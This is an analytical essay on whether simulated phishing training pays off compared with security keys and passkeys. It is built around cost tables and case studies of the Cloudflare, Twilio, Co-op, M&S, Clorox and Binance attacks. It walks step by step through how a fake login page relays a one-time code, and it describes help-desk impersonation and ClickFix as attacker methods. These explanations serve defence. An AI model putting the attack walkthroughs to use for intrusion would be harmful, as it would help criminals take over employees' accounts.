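The specialist's time is easy to underestimate. Brunken and colleagues, whom Ho and colleagues cite, studied these hidden costs in a 2023 paper, "To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources". In the San Diego trial, for example, a misconfigured filter quarantined nearly all the simulated emails for part of the control group in two of the months. The Swiss company in the first Lain trial had to cancel a simulated email that appeared to come from the chief executive because it caused so much confusion.

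The benefit depends on how many real phishing emails get through the filters. If each person receives r of them a year and training prevents 1.7 clicks per 100 emails, the employer avoids 1,000 × r × 0.017 = 17r clicks. Each avoided click then costs

$25,000 / 17r, or about $1,470 / r.

The cost is $294 if each person receives five real phishing emails a year, and $74 if they receive 20. The real campaigns that staff reported at the Swiss company suggest a lower number, about 1.2 per employee per year, which would raise the cost to more than $1,200. That count leaves out campaigns that nobody reported.

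If an annual course takes 45 minutes, 1,000 employees would spend 750 hours on it, worth about $26,000. This would double the total cost, and Ho and colleagues could not detect a benefit from such training.

Whether $294 is too much depends on what a click leads to. If a stolen password is enough to get into the company's systems, many employers would gladly pay $294 to prevent the theft. If only one click in 14 does any damage, preventing one harmful click costs about $4,100. Even that could be worth it, because a single fake invoice can cost far more. Embedded training may pay for itself at some organisations, particularly those with weak technical controls, and the trials don't show that it costs more than it saves.

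The stronger objection is that the money could do more elsewhere. In the first Lain trial, warnings reduced clicks by about 6.6 percentage points, nearly four times as much as San Diego's lessons. Assuming five real phishing emails per person, warnings would prevent about 330 clicks a year instead of 85, if they appeared on all of those emails and worked as well as in the trial. Ho and colleagues suggest that an organisation with a limited budget would probably get a better return from security keys or password managers.

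### Why employers still buy it

Many employers have to provide security training, and Rozema and Davis list some of the rules. HIPAA, the American law on health data, requires security awareness training in healthcare organisations, and the payment card industry's security standard and the EU's data protection law encourage or require something similar. ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, also calls for awareness programmes. The US health department also recommends monthly simulated phishing for medium and large healthcare organisations. University of Chicago's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Common Types of Cybersecurity Training* notes that insurance or regulation often makes annual training mandatory, although little public research supports it.

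If a $25,000 programme keeps an insurance policy valid or satisfies an important customer's auditor, it is worth the money even if it prevents no clicks. But the company then has little reason to pay more for a better programme, because an auditor can easily check how many people completed a course but not how many attacks it prevented.

Rozema and Davis point out that a company with a target for simulated phishing, such as a click rate of about 2%, can reach it by sending easier emails. In their trial, 7.0% of recipients clicked on easy emails and 15.0% on difficult ones. A manager who sends easier emails can report a better click rate to the board even though staff are no better prepared for a convincing attack.

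Some vendors now accept the negative results. In *Traditional phishing training doesn't work* (2025), the Belgian training company Phished welcomes the San Diego trial as proof of what it had said for years, and recommends its own email protection product instead. That product also needs to be tested in a trial with a control group.

Compliance rules can hinder such trials. Rozema and Davis had few untrained employees because the firm needed most of its staff to complete the annual training on time. A regulator could fix this at little cost by letting companies postpone training for a random half of their staff, provided they publish the results.

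## How do security keys stop stolen passwords from being used?

Even after training, some employees will type their password into a fake site, so an employer may do better to make the stolen password useless. Many try to do this with one-time codes, which the user gets by text message or from an app and types in after the password. Codes stop a thief who has only bought a list of old passwords, but they are weaker against phishing, because a fake site can collect the code along with the password.

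### How a fake site relays a one-time code

Cloudflare (2022), an internet infrastructure company, analysed a phishing site that attackers had aimed at its own staff. It reconstructed the attack as follows:

1. The victim types a username and password into the fake login page, which immediately sends them to the attacker through the messaging app Telegram.
2. The attacker enters them on the company's real login page.
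3. The real login system texts the victim a code, or waits for one from the victim's app.
4. The fake page shows a box for the code, and the victim fills it in.
5. The attacker receives the code and enters it on the real page before it expires.

The victim gets a genuine code when she would expect one, so little except the page's address reveals the fraud. Short expiry times don't help much, because half a minute is enough for an attacker who is waiting for the code. App codes change every 30 to 60 seconds and texted codes can stay valid for hours, according to *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019). The basic weakness is that the code is the same whichever site the user types it into, so the real login system can't detect that it came through a fake one.

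Better wording in the text message can reduce the problem. Doerfler and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers talked half of the participants into handing over a texted code. When the message included a clearer warning, only 8% did so. Changing the message costs almost nothing, but at that rate 80 people in a company of 1,000 could still give the code away.

### Registration and login

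A security key gives the user nothing that an attacker could trick them into handing over. In *Security Keys*, Lang, Czeskis and colleagues (2016) described the design they had developed at Google. An attacker might imitate a bank's site at an address such as bamk.com, they wrote, and "we assume that most users will fall for this trick." The login therefore had to be safe even when the fake site completely convinced the user.

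A security key uses key pairs, each made up of a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may see. The device signs data with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

Suppose a customer registers her security key at bank.com:

1. The bank's server sends her browser a challenge, which is a random number for this one occasion.
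2. The browser passes a digest of the challenge to the security key, together with the address bank.com. It takes the address from its own connection, so neither the customer nor the page can supply a different one.
3. She touches the security key, and it creates a new key pair for bank.com alone.
4. It returns the public key, a signature, and a "key handle" that will let it find the private key again.
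5. The server checks the signature and stores the public key and the handle with her account.

When she logs in later, she types her password as usual, and then:

1. The server sends the browser a new challenge and the stored handle.
2. The browser passes these to the security key, again adding the address of the site it is connected to.
3. The security key compares that address with the one linked to the handle. If they differ, it rejects the request.
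4. If they match, she touches the device, and it signs the challenge digest together with a counter that goes up with every signature.
5. The server checks the signature with her public key and lets her in if it is valid.

With c for the digest and n for the counter, the device computes

s = Sign(private key, c, n),

and the server accepts s only if it matches the public key and the challenge that the server has just issued. A recorded signature is useless later because the next challenge will be different. The counter helps to expose a copied device, since the original and the copy will soon be out of step and the server will receive a number that has failed to rise.

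One device can serve any number of websites, so a person doesn't have to buy a separate one for each account. In Google's version, the handle is the private key, encrypted together with the website's address under a secret that never leaves the device. The websites store the handles, so the device needs very little memory.

### Why the proof fails at a fake address

Suppose the customer opens bamk.com, believes it is her bank and types her password. The attacker enters the password at bank.com, receives the real challenge and handle, and passes both to the fake page. Her browser sends them to the security key along with the address bamk.com, because that is the site it is connected to. The key finds that the handle belongs to bank.com and signs nothing, even if she touches it repeatedly.

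The attacker could instead have the fake page register a new key pair for bamk.com. The security key would create one, but the bank has no record of the new public key and would reject its signatures. The attacker can't talk her into reading out the private key either, because she can't get it out of the device.

Security keys use origin binding, which makes a login proof created for one web address useless at any other. A machine compares the addresses exactly, so users don't need to be told to inspect them. The devices that Lang and colleagues tested took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds to produce a signature.

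Origin binding works only if the browser has not been compromised and correctly identifies who controls bank.com. An attacker on the network with a forged certificate could make the browser report the bank's real address while it is connected to the attacker. Where the browser supports it, the design therefore also checks that the customer and the bank are at two ends of the same encrypted connection. Other attacks avoid the login, for example by taking over a session after the customer has logged in.

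### Google's experience

Google gave security keys to more than 50,000 employees over about two years. Lang and colleagues compared the keys with the one-time codes staff had used before, most of which came from a USB device that typed the code when touched.

Employees logged in much faster with keys, including the time to type the password. One likely reason is that most had a tiny key that stayed in the computer's USB port, so they only had to touch it. Users of the old device also had to click on the right box before entering the code and submit the form afterwards. During the period studied, 3% of logins with codes failed and none with keys did. These failure rates measure convenience, not how many attacks the keys stopped.

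The helpdesk also had less work. Support incidents rose slightly while Google was handing out the keys and then fell, and codes caused more incidents per employee than keys throughout. Google's support staff estimated that the change saved thousands of hours a year. If the total were 5,000 hours, that would be a modest saving of six minutes a year for each of 50,000 people.

Google spent more on hardware because, although a key cost about as much as the old code device, the company provided one for each computer, or roughly two per person. Lang and colleagues thought the time saved was worth the extra expense. Their comparison of login times is only suggestive, since it covered two days and gave more weight to people who log in often.

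They had no figure for the security benefit, which they said was hard to measure because it consists of things that didn't happen. Google gave a partial answer in 2018, when it had more than 85,000 employees. It told KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security news site, that it had had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since it began requiring keys in early 2017.

Herley estimates that 0.37% of people type a password into a phishing site each year. At that rate, about 315 Google employees would have done so annually. But Google has better mail filters than most people and many more security experts, so its true number may have been much lower.

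Google's statement is also much weaker evidence than a controlled trial. Every employee had to use keys, so there was no comparison group, and Google didn't say how many takeovers it had suffered when staff used codes. Other defences may have improved at the same time. "Reported or confirmed" leaves out any takeover that nobody noticed, and Google had helped to design the product it was praising. Still, the result is what we would expect from the keys' design, and a string of takeovers would have been strong evidence against that design.

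### Cloudflare and Twilio

In the summer of 2022, attackers sent similar text messages to employees of Cloudflare and of Twilio, a communications company, which allows a rough comparison. The messages linked to copies of each company's Okta login page. The table combines Cloudflare's account with Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022).

| | Cloudflare | Twilio |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | At least 76 employees, in less than a minute on 20 July | Hundreds of messages to current and former employees in mid-July |
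| Passwords given away | By three employees | By "some" employees |
| Second proof of identity | A security key, for every application | Not stated, but Twilio strengthened it afterwards |
| Outcome | No systems breached | Attackers reached internal tools; 209 customers and 93 users of its Authy app affected |

Three stolen passwords among 76 people is a failure rate of about 4%. Many employers would be pleased with that, but even one stolen password is too many for a company that relies on passwords. Training would have to cut the individual rate to about 0.07%, or one person in 1,500, to bring the chance of at least one stolen password among 76 people down to 5%. None of the trials of phishing training came close to a rate that low.

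Cloudflare had other defences in place. Staff began reporting the messages within a minute, to a security team that works around the clock. Two minutes later the team had confirmed that company devices were blocking the fake site. It also suspended accounts as it found they were at risk. Cloudflare's software would have stopped the remote-control program that the site tried to install on victims' computers. The company doesn't punish people for clicking, which probably helps explain the quick reports, and it didn't reprimand the three employees.

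These defences may have limited the damage even without keys, but they were probably too slow to prevent every login, since an attacker can relay a code in less than a minute. The messages also went to personal phones, which a block on company devices doesn't cover, and the fake site stayed up for another 34 minutes after the team verified the block.

The best evidence for security keys comes from Cloudflare's login records, which show that the attacker entered correct passwords but failed when asked for a key. This evidence doesn't depend on comparing Cloudflare with Twilio. That comparison is rough because Twilio received more messages, from attackers who kept returning with new phone numbers and sites, and may have differed from Cloudflare in many other ways. Cloudflare also sells several of the products it credits in its account. But Twilio seems to have reached the same conclusion about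 keys, because it gave them to all its employees after the attack, though it also ordered more training.

### How other login methods compare

Doerfler and colleagues tested several login methods against real attacks, using records of attempts to break into Google accounts in the spring of 2018. In these attempts the attacker already had the password, and the study measured how often a second check stopped the login. It also sampled logins by account owners who had chosen to use two-factor authentication.

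| Second proof of identity | Ordinary phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped | Owners' logins completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 96% | 76% | 82% |
| Code from an app | 94% | Too few to say | 75% |
| Tapping "yes" on a phone | 99% | 90% | 76% |
| Security key | 100% | Two out of two | 67% |

Codes did much better here than the relay attack would suggest, partly because many phishers didn't try very hard. When asked for a texted code, 38% of them looked for another way in, which the researchers counted as a successful defence. Attackers who had picked out a particular victim got past texted codes about a quarter of the time. The 96% therefore reflects the effort ordinary phishers made in 2018, and it could fall as ready-made tools for relaying codes spread.

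Some weaker alternatives to security keys hardly worked. Google sometimes asked people where they had last logged in, but this stopped only 10% of phishers, presumably because the fake sites had collected the answer along with the password.

The perfect score for security keys has a margin of error of 28 percentage points, which implies a sample of only about ten attacks. Doerfler and colleagues nevertheless say that keys are the only complete guarantee against remote password theft. The sample is too small to support that claim, though origin binding gives a good reason to expect keys to outperform codes.

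Keys were the least convenient method. Their owners completed only 67% of logins with them, compared with 82% for texted codes. Nearly everyone who tried the key succeeded, so when owners didn't log in with it, it was usually because they didn't have it with them or preferred another method. Google's own staff, by contrast, mostly left the key in the computer. An employer who wants Google's results should probably copy that arrangement too, instead of giving each person one key to carry.

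### Passkeys in 2026

A passkey works on the same principle but usually needs no separate device. A phone or computer holds the private key, and the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. Some passkeys stay on one device, while others sync to the user's other devices. A passkey can also replace the password, so that login has no password for a phisher to steal.

People use 5 billion passkeys worldwide, according to *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard. The alliance surveyed 11,000 consumers in ten countries and found that 75% had set up a passkey on at least one account. Among organisations with 500 or more employees, 68% had introduced passkeys for staff or were testing them. But Biometric Update's *Passkey adoption stalls at scale despite strong interest, new study shows* describes a survey in which only 13%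 of organisations had deployed passkeys at scale.

People also use passkeys less often than they set them up. Nine large companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, supplied data for FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025). On average, 93% of their accounts could have a passkey and 36% did, but passkeys accounted for only 26% of logins. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that customers of Dashlane, a password manager, used passkeys for 28% of their Google logins, 18% at PayPal and 8% at eBay. Dashlane's customers sought out a security product, so the general public may well use passkeys less.

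Workplaces have a similar gap. In 57% of the organisations the alliance surveyed, employees mainly logged in with a password, with or without a code, while 30% mainly used passkeys. Even specialists are slow to change. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 1,890 technology and security professionals by Yubico, which makes security keys, and the login company Okta. The most common way to log in to work was a username and password, at 43%. Half had received a password when they started the job, which suggests that IT departments could change a lot by starting new staff on a different login method.

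Governments and large technology companies are moving away from passwords. Microsoft announced in May 2025 that new accounts would have no password by default, as Computer Weekly reported. In April 2026, Britain's NCSC began recommending passkeys wherever a service supports them, in *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* (2026). *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the government has since started offering them to the more than 23 million users of its own login service. But one in four major apps and services, including Netflix and Spotify, had no passkeys in June, according to SC Media's *Website shames companies for not offering passkeys* (2026).

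Setting up a passkey protects an account only partly if the password still works. *Using a passkey to sign in to GOV.UK One Login* (2026) explains that someone who loses a passkey for the British government's service can sign in with a password and a security code. That is reasonable for a service that can't lock citizens out, but a fake site could still relay the password and code. Few companies have been willing to make passkeys compulsory. One exception is LY Corporation, which has set Yahoo Japan's users a deadline of spring 2027. Cloudflare's keys worked so well partly because no application accepted a weaker way to sign in.

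### What keys would cost one firm

The 1,000-employee firm considered earlier would spend about $25,000 a year on simulated phishing and lessons. The table shows the estimated cost of giving it security keys instead, again valuing an hour at $35 for ordinary staff and $60 for specialists. All the quantities are assumptions. The assumed price of $30 per key is meant to be cautious, since basic keys cost $20 in 2018 and some cost as little as $6 in 2016.

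| Yearly cost for 1,000 staff | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | Two per person at $30, replaced every five years | $12,000 |
| Setting them up | 30 minutes per person every five years | $3,500 |
| Lost keys | 100 a year, at $30 plus 30 minutes each for the employee and a specialist | $7,750 |
| Account recovery | 300 cases a year, taking both people 20 minutes | $9,500 |
| Old software | $50,000 of changes, spread over five years | $10,000 |
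| Administration | 5 hours of a specialist's time a month | $3,600 |
| Total | | About $46,000 |

Using keys therefore costs nearly twice as much as training, and only about a quarter of the money goes on the keys themselves. Their relative value also depends on how much harm each prevents. The lessons in the San Diego trial reduced clicks by about 12%. If harm falls in the same proportion, training prevents 12% of the firm's phishing losses for $25,000. Keys cost 1.85 times as much, so they would be equally good value if they prevented 23% of the losses.

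Security keys should easily manage that at a firm where most losses start with a stolen password. They might not at a firm whose main problem is fake invoices, because an employee can pay one without revealing her password. The calculation also assumes that the firm doesn't yet use a second proof of identity. If it already uses codes, both keys and training have less harm left to prevent.

However, a firm that uses codes may also save employees time by switching to keys. The companies in the Passkey Index reported that logging in took 8.5 seconds with a passkey and 31.2 seconds with older multifactor methods. If each employee logged in once a day for 230 working days, saving 22.7 seconds each time would be worth about $51,000 a year, more than the total cost of the keys. The saving would probably be smaller here, because the employees in this example still type a password before touching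 the key. Saving ten seconds per login would be worth about $22,000 a year and would reduce the net cost to $24,000, roughly the cost of training.

At a firm that currently uses only passwords, however, employees lose time worth about $11,000 a year if the key adds five seconds to each login. Keys then have to prevent 28% of the losses to match training. Such a firm also has the most to gain, because an attacker needs only a stolen password to get in.

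The cost of adapting old software is the least certain item and the most likely to make the estimate wrong. In the alliance's survey, 38% of organisations named compatibility with old internal systems as a barrier, ahead of budget approval (35%) and account recovery (33%). Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC hasn't yet recommended passkeys for business applications for much the same reason. If the changes cost $250,000 instead of $50,000, the yearly total would rise to about $86,000, and the keys would have to prevent 43% of the losses to break even. A firm might then do better to protect email and payments first and leave the old stock-control system for later, provided a stolen password for that system can't give access to anything important.

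The firm shouldn't try too hard to cut the cost of account recovery. A helpdesk that replaces a lost key after a quick phone call gives attackers an easy way around security keys, so the 20 minutes per case have to include a proper identity check. Giving each employee a second key makes these calls rarer. In the alliance's survey, 89% of organisations were confident that they could restore access after someone lost a passkey, but their confidence doesn't show that they would restore it to the right person.

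Some of this work may replace existing work, because people who don't use passwords don't need them reset. The summary of the alliance's 2026 report mentions "35% reductions in helpdesk costs", but the detailed results show only that 35% of organisations reported fewer password reset requests, not how many fewer. The Passkey Index gives a reduction of up to 81% in login-related incidents, but that is the best result among the nine companies, and a typical firm should expect less.

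Storing passkeys on computers and phones that staff already have would save the $12,000 for keys and $3,000 for replacing lost ones, bringing the total down to about $31,000. But among organisations that reported technical barriers, 39% named shared computers, such as those in shops and on factory floors, and the same proportion worried about synced passkeys being exported. Half of the organisations that use passkeys combine synced ones with ones that stay on a single device. This firm could do the same by buying keys only for its administrators and people who share a computer.

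## What can attackers still do when passwords are useless to them?

A security key protects the step where users prove their identity to a website. An attacker who can't fake that proof can look for a way around it or wait until the user has logged in. Each remaining attack works because a different assumption fails.

| What the attacker does | Assumption that fails | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in by a weaker method | The key is the only way in | Remove the fallback |
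| Steals a session after login | Only the person who logged in can use the session | Bind the session to the device |
| Gets a user to approve a malicious app or device | Access always begins with the attacker logging in | Let only administrators give approval |
| Persuades a help desk to reset an account | The login belongs to the right person | Check identity before any reset |
| Gets a user to run a program | The computer does only what its user intends | Allow only approved programs, and limit what each computer can reach |
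| Persuades someone to send money | An authorised employee makes only proper payments | Confirm new payment details through a second channel |

### How break-ins start

*M-Trends 2026* covers break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025. The most common starting point was a software flaw, which usually lets the attacker in without a login. Voice phishing, in which the attacker deceives someone by phone, came second. SecurityWeek reports that it came first in break-ins to cloud services.

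| How the attacker got in | All investigations | Cloud break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% |
| Stolen login credentials | 9% | 16% |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |
| Malicious insider | 6% | 14% |
| Supplier or other third party | 5% | 17% |

Microsoft's figures seem to contradict these. According to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*, more than 97% of attacks on logins are attempts to guess passwords. SOCRadar, a security company summarising the same data, says under 3% are session theft, relayed logins, malicious app approvals and attacks on the multifactor system combined.

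Microsoft counts attempts, while Mandiant counts break-ins. Guessing passwords takes almost no effort, so attackers do it often. As an invented example, suppose that one guess in 100,000 succeeds, compared with one in 100 of the more elaborate attacks. A million attempts might then include 970,000 guesses, of which about 10 succeed, and 30,000 elaborate attacks, of which 300 succeed. The elaborate attacks would be 3% of the attempts but about 97% of the break-ins, so a small share of attempts can still be a serious problem.

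The same difficulty affects a well-known claim in Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) that multifactor authentication can block over 99% of attacks on logins. A method that stopped all password guessing but only two-thirds of other attacks would reach 99%.

Microsoft sells login products, and Mandiant and Verizon sell security services, so all three benefit when customers worry about break-ins. Mandiant's sample also leans towards incidents serious enough to bring in outside investigators. Still, Mandiant and Verizon report similar shares for software flaws, at 32% and 31%. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), such flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the Verizon report's 19 years.

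### Going around the login

Weaker login methods survive mostly because some accounts can't easily use a stronger one. Help Net Security mentions gaps in multifactor coverage for service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people. A program can't touch a security key, so its account may still rely on a password that nobody has changed for years. If 980 of a firm's 1,000 accounts require a key, an attacker who can easily try them all will find the other 20. The firm therefore gains disproportionately from securing the last few accounts, particularly if they have wide access.

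Attackers can still steal a session after the user has logged in. The website gives the browser a piece of data called a token so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. Malicious software on the computer can copy the token, and whoever has the copy can continue the session elsewhere. Origin binding doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never has to log in.

Websites can bind the session to the device. The browser creates a private key that stays in the computer's hardware, and it must regularly use that key to sign a new challenge from the website. A copied token soon stops working on any other machine. Malicious software can still use the session from the victim's own computer, but the attacker loses access once the victim's employer cleans or disconnects it.

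An attacker may not need to steal a session if the victim grants access voluntarily. In the first half of 2025, a group that Mandiant calls UNC6040 phoned employees and talked them into approving an app on their company's cloud service. The app looked like a legitimate one, but the attackers controlled it and used it to collect the company's data. The victims later received demands for money to keep the data private.

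A security key would not stop an employee from approving an attacker's app, because the approval happens on the real website. The company can prevent this by letting only administrators approve new apps, but staff then have to wait for useful apps too. If they request 100 apps a year and an administrator spends 20 minutes reviewing each, the reviews cost about $2,000 a year at $60 an hour. That is cheap for a firm of 1,000 people, though the delays may cost more.

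### The help desk

In April 2025, criminals attacked the British retailers Marks & Spencer (M&S) and Co-op within about a week of each other. Early press reports blamed help desks that had reset passwords for impostors. Witnesses from both companies later testified about the attacks to a parliamentary committee, and their accounts differ in how far they confirm those reports.

Rob Elsey, Co-op's head of technology, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that attackers had impersonated an employee, answered several security questions correctly and got the employee's account reset. They began to misuse the account about an hour later. Co-op's systems detected this within minutes, but the attackers still copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth.

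M&S gave a vaguer account. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the same Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the attackers had used "sophisticated impersonation", had the details of the person they were posing as, and had got in partly through a third party. He didn't say that a help desk had reset a password. M&S had multifactor authentication and had tripled its security staff to 80 over two or three years. It still took two days to discover the break-in, and it expected to lose about £300 million in profit before insurance and other recoveries.

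Neither company said whether it used security keys. Keys would have made little difference at Co-op if the same help desk could replace a lost one.

Co-op limited the damage partly because its shops, payments and online business ran on separate parts of its network, so they kept working while the company rebuilt about 40 important machines. Norman said that M&S's mixture of old and new systems was harder to divide up. That may explain some of the difference between the two companies, but M&S also makes a third of its clothing and home sales online, so it had more to lose when it shut systems down.

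The American company Clorox is suing Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, over a 2023 attack. The Record reports that Clorox is seeking $380 million and alleges that Cognizant repeatedly gave login details to the attackers. According to CPO Magazine, Clorox had told the help desk to send callers to a self-service reset tool, or else to ask for an identification number and a manager's name. Clorox says that staff skipped these checks, but no court has yet established whether they did.

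Co-op's help desk made a check that the impostor could pass, while Clorox alleges that its help desk made none. The two failures need different remedies. Security questions share the weakness of passwords, since anyone who learns the answers can repeat them. A better check doesn't depend on what the caller says. For example, the help desk can call the number already on file, require a visit to the office or contact a manager itself for confirmation. Reset software can prevent skipped checks by blocking a new login until someone has completed them.

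An automatic message to the employee's other devices after a reset would also help, since Co-op had an hour between the reset and the first misuse. But other firms may have less time. Mandiant has seen one group break in and pass its access to another in under 30 seconds, so a firm should also temporarily block dangerous actions from newly reset accounts.

In *Incidents impacting retailers*, the NCSC's response to the attacks, Ellison and Whitehouse advised companies to review how help desks check identity before resets, especially for accounts with extra privileges. It is sensible to start with those accounts. If a proper check takes 20 minutes and 15 of a help desk's 300 resets a year involve administrators, checking only those 15 takes five hours, compared with 100 hours for checking everyone. However, an attacker may be able to gain extra privileges after taking over an ordinary account.

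### Programs that users run themselves

A user who runs a malicious program gives the attacker access to a computer that is already logged in. In a technique called ClickFix, a web page tells visitors to run a command, supposedly to fix a problem or prove they are human. Google identified dozens of groups using it in 2025. An employer can block command tools for staff who never need them, but software engineers run unfamiliar code as part of their job.

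The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 began with engineers. The known details come mostly from Binance's own report, as described in AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) and by Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*:

1. In June, an engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets (the systems that hold its cryptocurrency) downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with.
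2. In September, another engineer was looking for a new job. After several interviews with a company that didn't exist, including a video call with its supposed chief executive, he downloaded a coding test that contained malicious software.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
4. On 29 October, they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. They emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency in four minutes, and went on taking others for nearly four hours.

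The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies involvement. The two articles don't explain how the attackers used the AI tool or what kind of login the stolen credentials belonged to, so it is unclear whether security keys would have stopped the last step. They would not have stopped the first two, in which the engineers ran the software themselves.

General advice about suspicious downloads would probably not have helped the second engineer much either. A coding test is a normal part of applying for a programming job, and someone secretly looking for another job has a good reason not to ask his employer's security team about the test.

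Limits later in the transfer process could have reduced the loss regardless of what the engineers did. The transfer service could have required approval from a second person on a separate machine, or capped how much could leave in an hour. With a cap of $100 million an hour, the loss over four hours would have been at most $400 million. A cap would have slowed withdrawals on busy days, which matters to an exchange, but Binance could have set it well above its normal traffic.

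### Payments that people make willingly

Payment fraud can succeed without any break-in. A clerk receives an invoice that appears to come from a regular supplier but lists a new bank account, and pays it. The clerk has logged in properly and has the authority to pay. By the FBI's count, business email compromise cost Americans 14 times as much as phishing and spoofing in 2025, although some of those losses involved stolen mailboxes that better logins would have protected.

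The standard control is to confirm any change of bank details through a second channel, usually by calling the supplier on a number already in the company's records, because the fraudster may answer the number in the email. If a firm handles 200 such changes a year and each call takes 15 minutes, the calls cost $1,750 a year at $35 an hour. If the average fraudulent invoice is for $200,000, preventing one fraud every 114 years covers that cost.

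That calculation is so favourable because the calls are rare. Clerks only have to call when an account number changes, and they don't have to study every email. Payment software can enforce part of this by holding the money until a second employee approves the change. But it can't verify whether the first clerk made the call or just ticked the box, so the control still depends partly on people.

### Does closing one route only move the attacker?

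Attackers who lose one route may take another, in which case security keys would change how attackers break into firms but not how often. Mandiant's figures are consistent with this. Email phishing fell from 22% of the break-ins it investigated in 2022 to 17% in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025, while voice phishing rose to 11%. Together they made up 17% in 2025, the same share as email alone in 2023.

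These figures can't settle the question because they are shares of a total, so email's share could fall just because other kinds of break-in became more common. Mandiant also refined its phishing categories for the 2026 edition, which may explain part of the change. A better test would count break-ins of every kind at similar firms as some of them adopted security keys.

In the absence of such a test, it helps to consider the attacker's own costs and benefits. An attempt is worth making if

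q × G > C,

where q is the chance of success, G is the gain and C is the cost of trying. Suppose a phone call takes half an hour of a criminal's time, worth $10, and succeeds one time in 50. It pays only if the victim is worth more than $500. An email that costs a tenth of a cent and succeeds one time in 10,000 pays if the victim is worth more than $10. Forcing criminals to use the phone would therefore protect everyone worth between $10 and $500 to them, even if every criminal was willing to switch.

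It would hardly protect a large company. Scattered Spider, the group suspected of attacking the British retailers, often poses as employees to deceive help desks (Krebs, 2025, *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group*). In July 2025, police arrested four people over the attacks. *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026) reports two guilty pleas in June 2026, but for a 2024 attack on London's transport authority, not for those on the retailers.

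American prosecutors allege that members of the group carried out 120 intrusions and that its victims paid at least $115 million, or about $960,000 per intrusion. If one attempt in 50 succeeded, a criminal could spend up to $19,000 on each attempt and still break even. C also includes the risk of prison, which evidently didn't deter everyone.

Longer attacks give defenders more chances to notice them. If an attack has five steps and the victim has an independent 20% chance of detecting each one, it has a 67% chance of detecting at least one. But detecting a step does not always stop the attack. Binance detected the first infection four months before the theft and replaced the computer and the credentials, but the attackers still had what they had learned about its staff.

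The extra cost of persuasion may also shrink. Mandiant says that attackers increasingly use language models to move from mass emails to personal conversations that build trust, although it doesn't regard AI as the direct cause of the breaches it saw in 2025. If AI cut the cost of the phone call from $10 to 10 cents without changing its success rate, any victim worth more than $5 would become a target. Defences that only make deception take more work would then lose much of their value, but origin binding wouldn't, because it doesn't depend on how convincing the deception is.

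Probably only some attacks will therefore shift to other methods. Better logins should reduce low-effort attacks on ordinary accounts, but a valuable target can justify the effort of trying another method. A large company can't assume that blocking one method will save everything it used to lose to it.

### Training for a few people

With these controls in place, a small number of people make most of the risky decisions that remain. Help-desk staff decide whether a caller is who she says she is, payment clerks decide whether a new account number is genuine, and administrators decide which apps to approve. A mistake in any of these decisions can be very costly, and each has a definite procedure that staff can practise, so the case for training these people is much stronger than the case for training everybody.

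Consider again a firm with 1,000 employees, of whom ten pay invoices or reset accounts. Every figure below is an assumption.

| Yearly amount | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 5% chance of losing $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Break-ins through the help desk | 1% chance of losing $2 million | $20,000 |
| **Expected loss** | | **$30,000** |
| Staff time | Ten people, four hours each at $35 | $1,400 |
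| Trainer | Preparing and running practice calls | $4,600 |
| **Cost of training** | | **$6,000** |

The training costs $600 per person and the expected loss is $3,000 per person, so the training passes Herley's test, ΔCost < Δp·H, if it removes more than 20% of the risk. Giving the same four hours to all 1,000 employees would cost $140,000 in wages alone. That is more than four times the expected loss, so the training would fail the test even if it eliminated the risk.

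Targeted training still has to work better than the lessons in the San Diego trial, which reduced clicks by about 12%. It might, because the ten employees would actually do the exercise and would practise one procedure instead of learning to judge every email. But the large trials of phishing training didn't test practice calls with help desks or payment clerks, so they provide no evidence that targeted training would reach the 20% target.

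The result also depends on which controls the firm already has. If enforced identity checks and calls to suppliers prevent 80% of the losses, only $6,000 is left, and the four-hour course would have to prevent all of it to break even. A one-hour drill that costs $1,200 would again need to prevent 20%. So the firm should introduce the controls first, then use the drill to make sure people carry them out under pressure. Managers have to support this by not complaining when the help desk keeps them waiting.

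A company the size of M&S can justify spending much more. If it had a 1% chance each year of another £300 million loss, the expected loss would be £3 million a year. Training 200 help-desk workers at £600 each would cost £120,000 and be worth it if it removed 4% of that risk.

The people who need training are not always easy to identify. The Binance engineer who took the coding test doesn't seem to have been on the wallet team, so a course for wallet developers would have missed him. His computer was dangerous because the attackers could use it to reach the wallet team's computers. Restricting the connections between engineers' computers would have dealt with the problem more directly than training every engineer.

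A firm can measure whether its drill works by having someone phone the help desk and ask for a reset without proper identification. It could train half the staff first, call everyone ten times over the following months, and compare how often each half skipped the identity check. With only ten people, one careless employee could distort the result, so several firms would do better to pool their data.

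## Is training a model against manipulation like training an employee?

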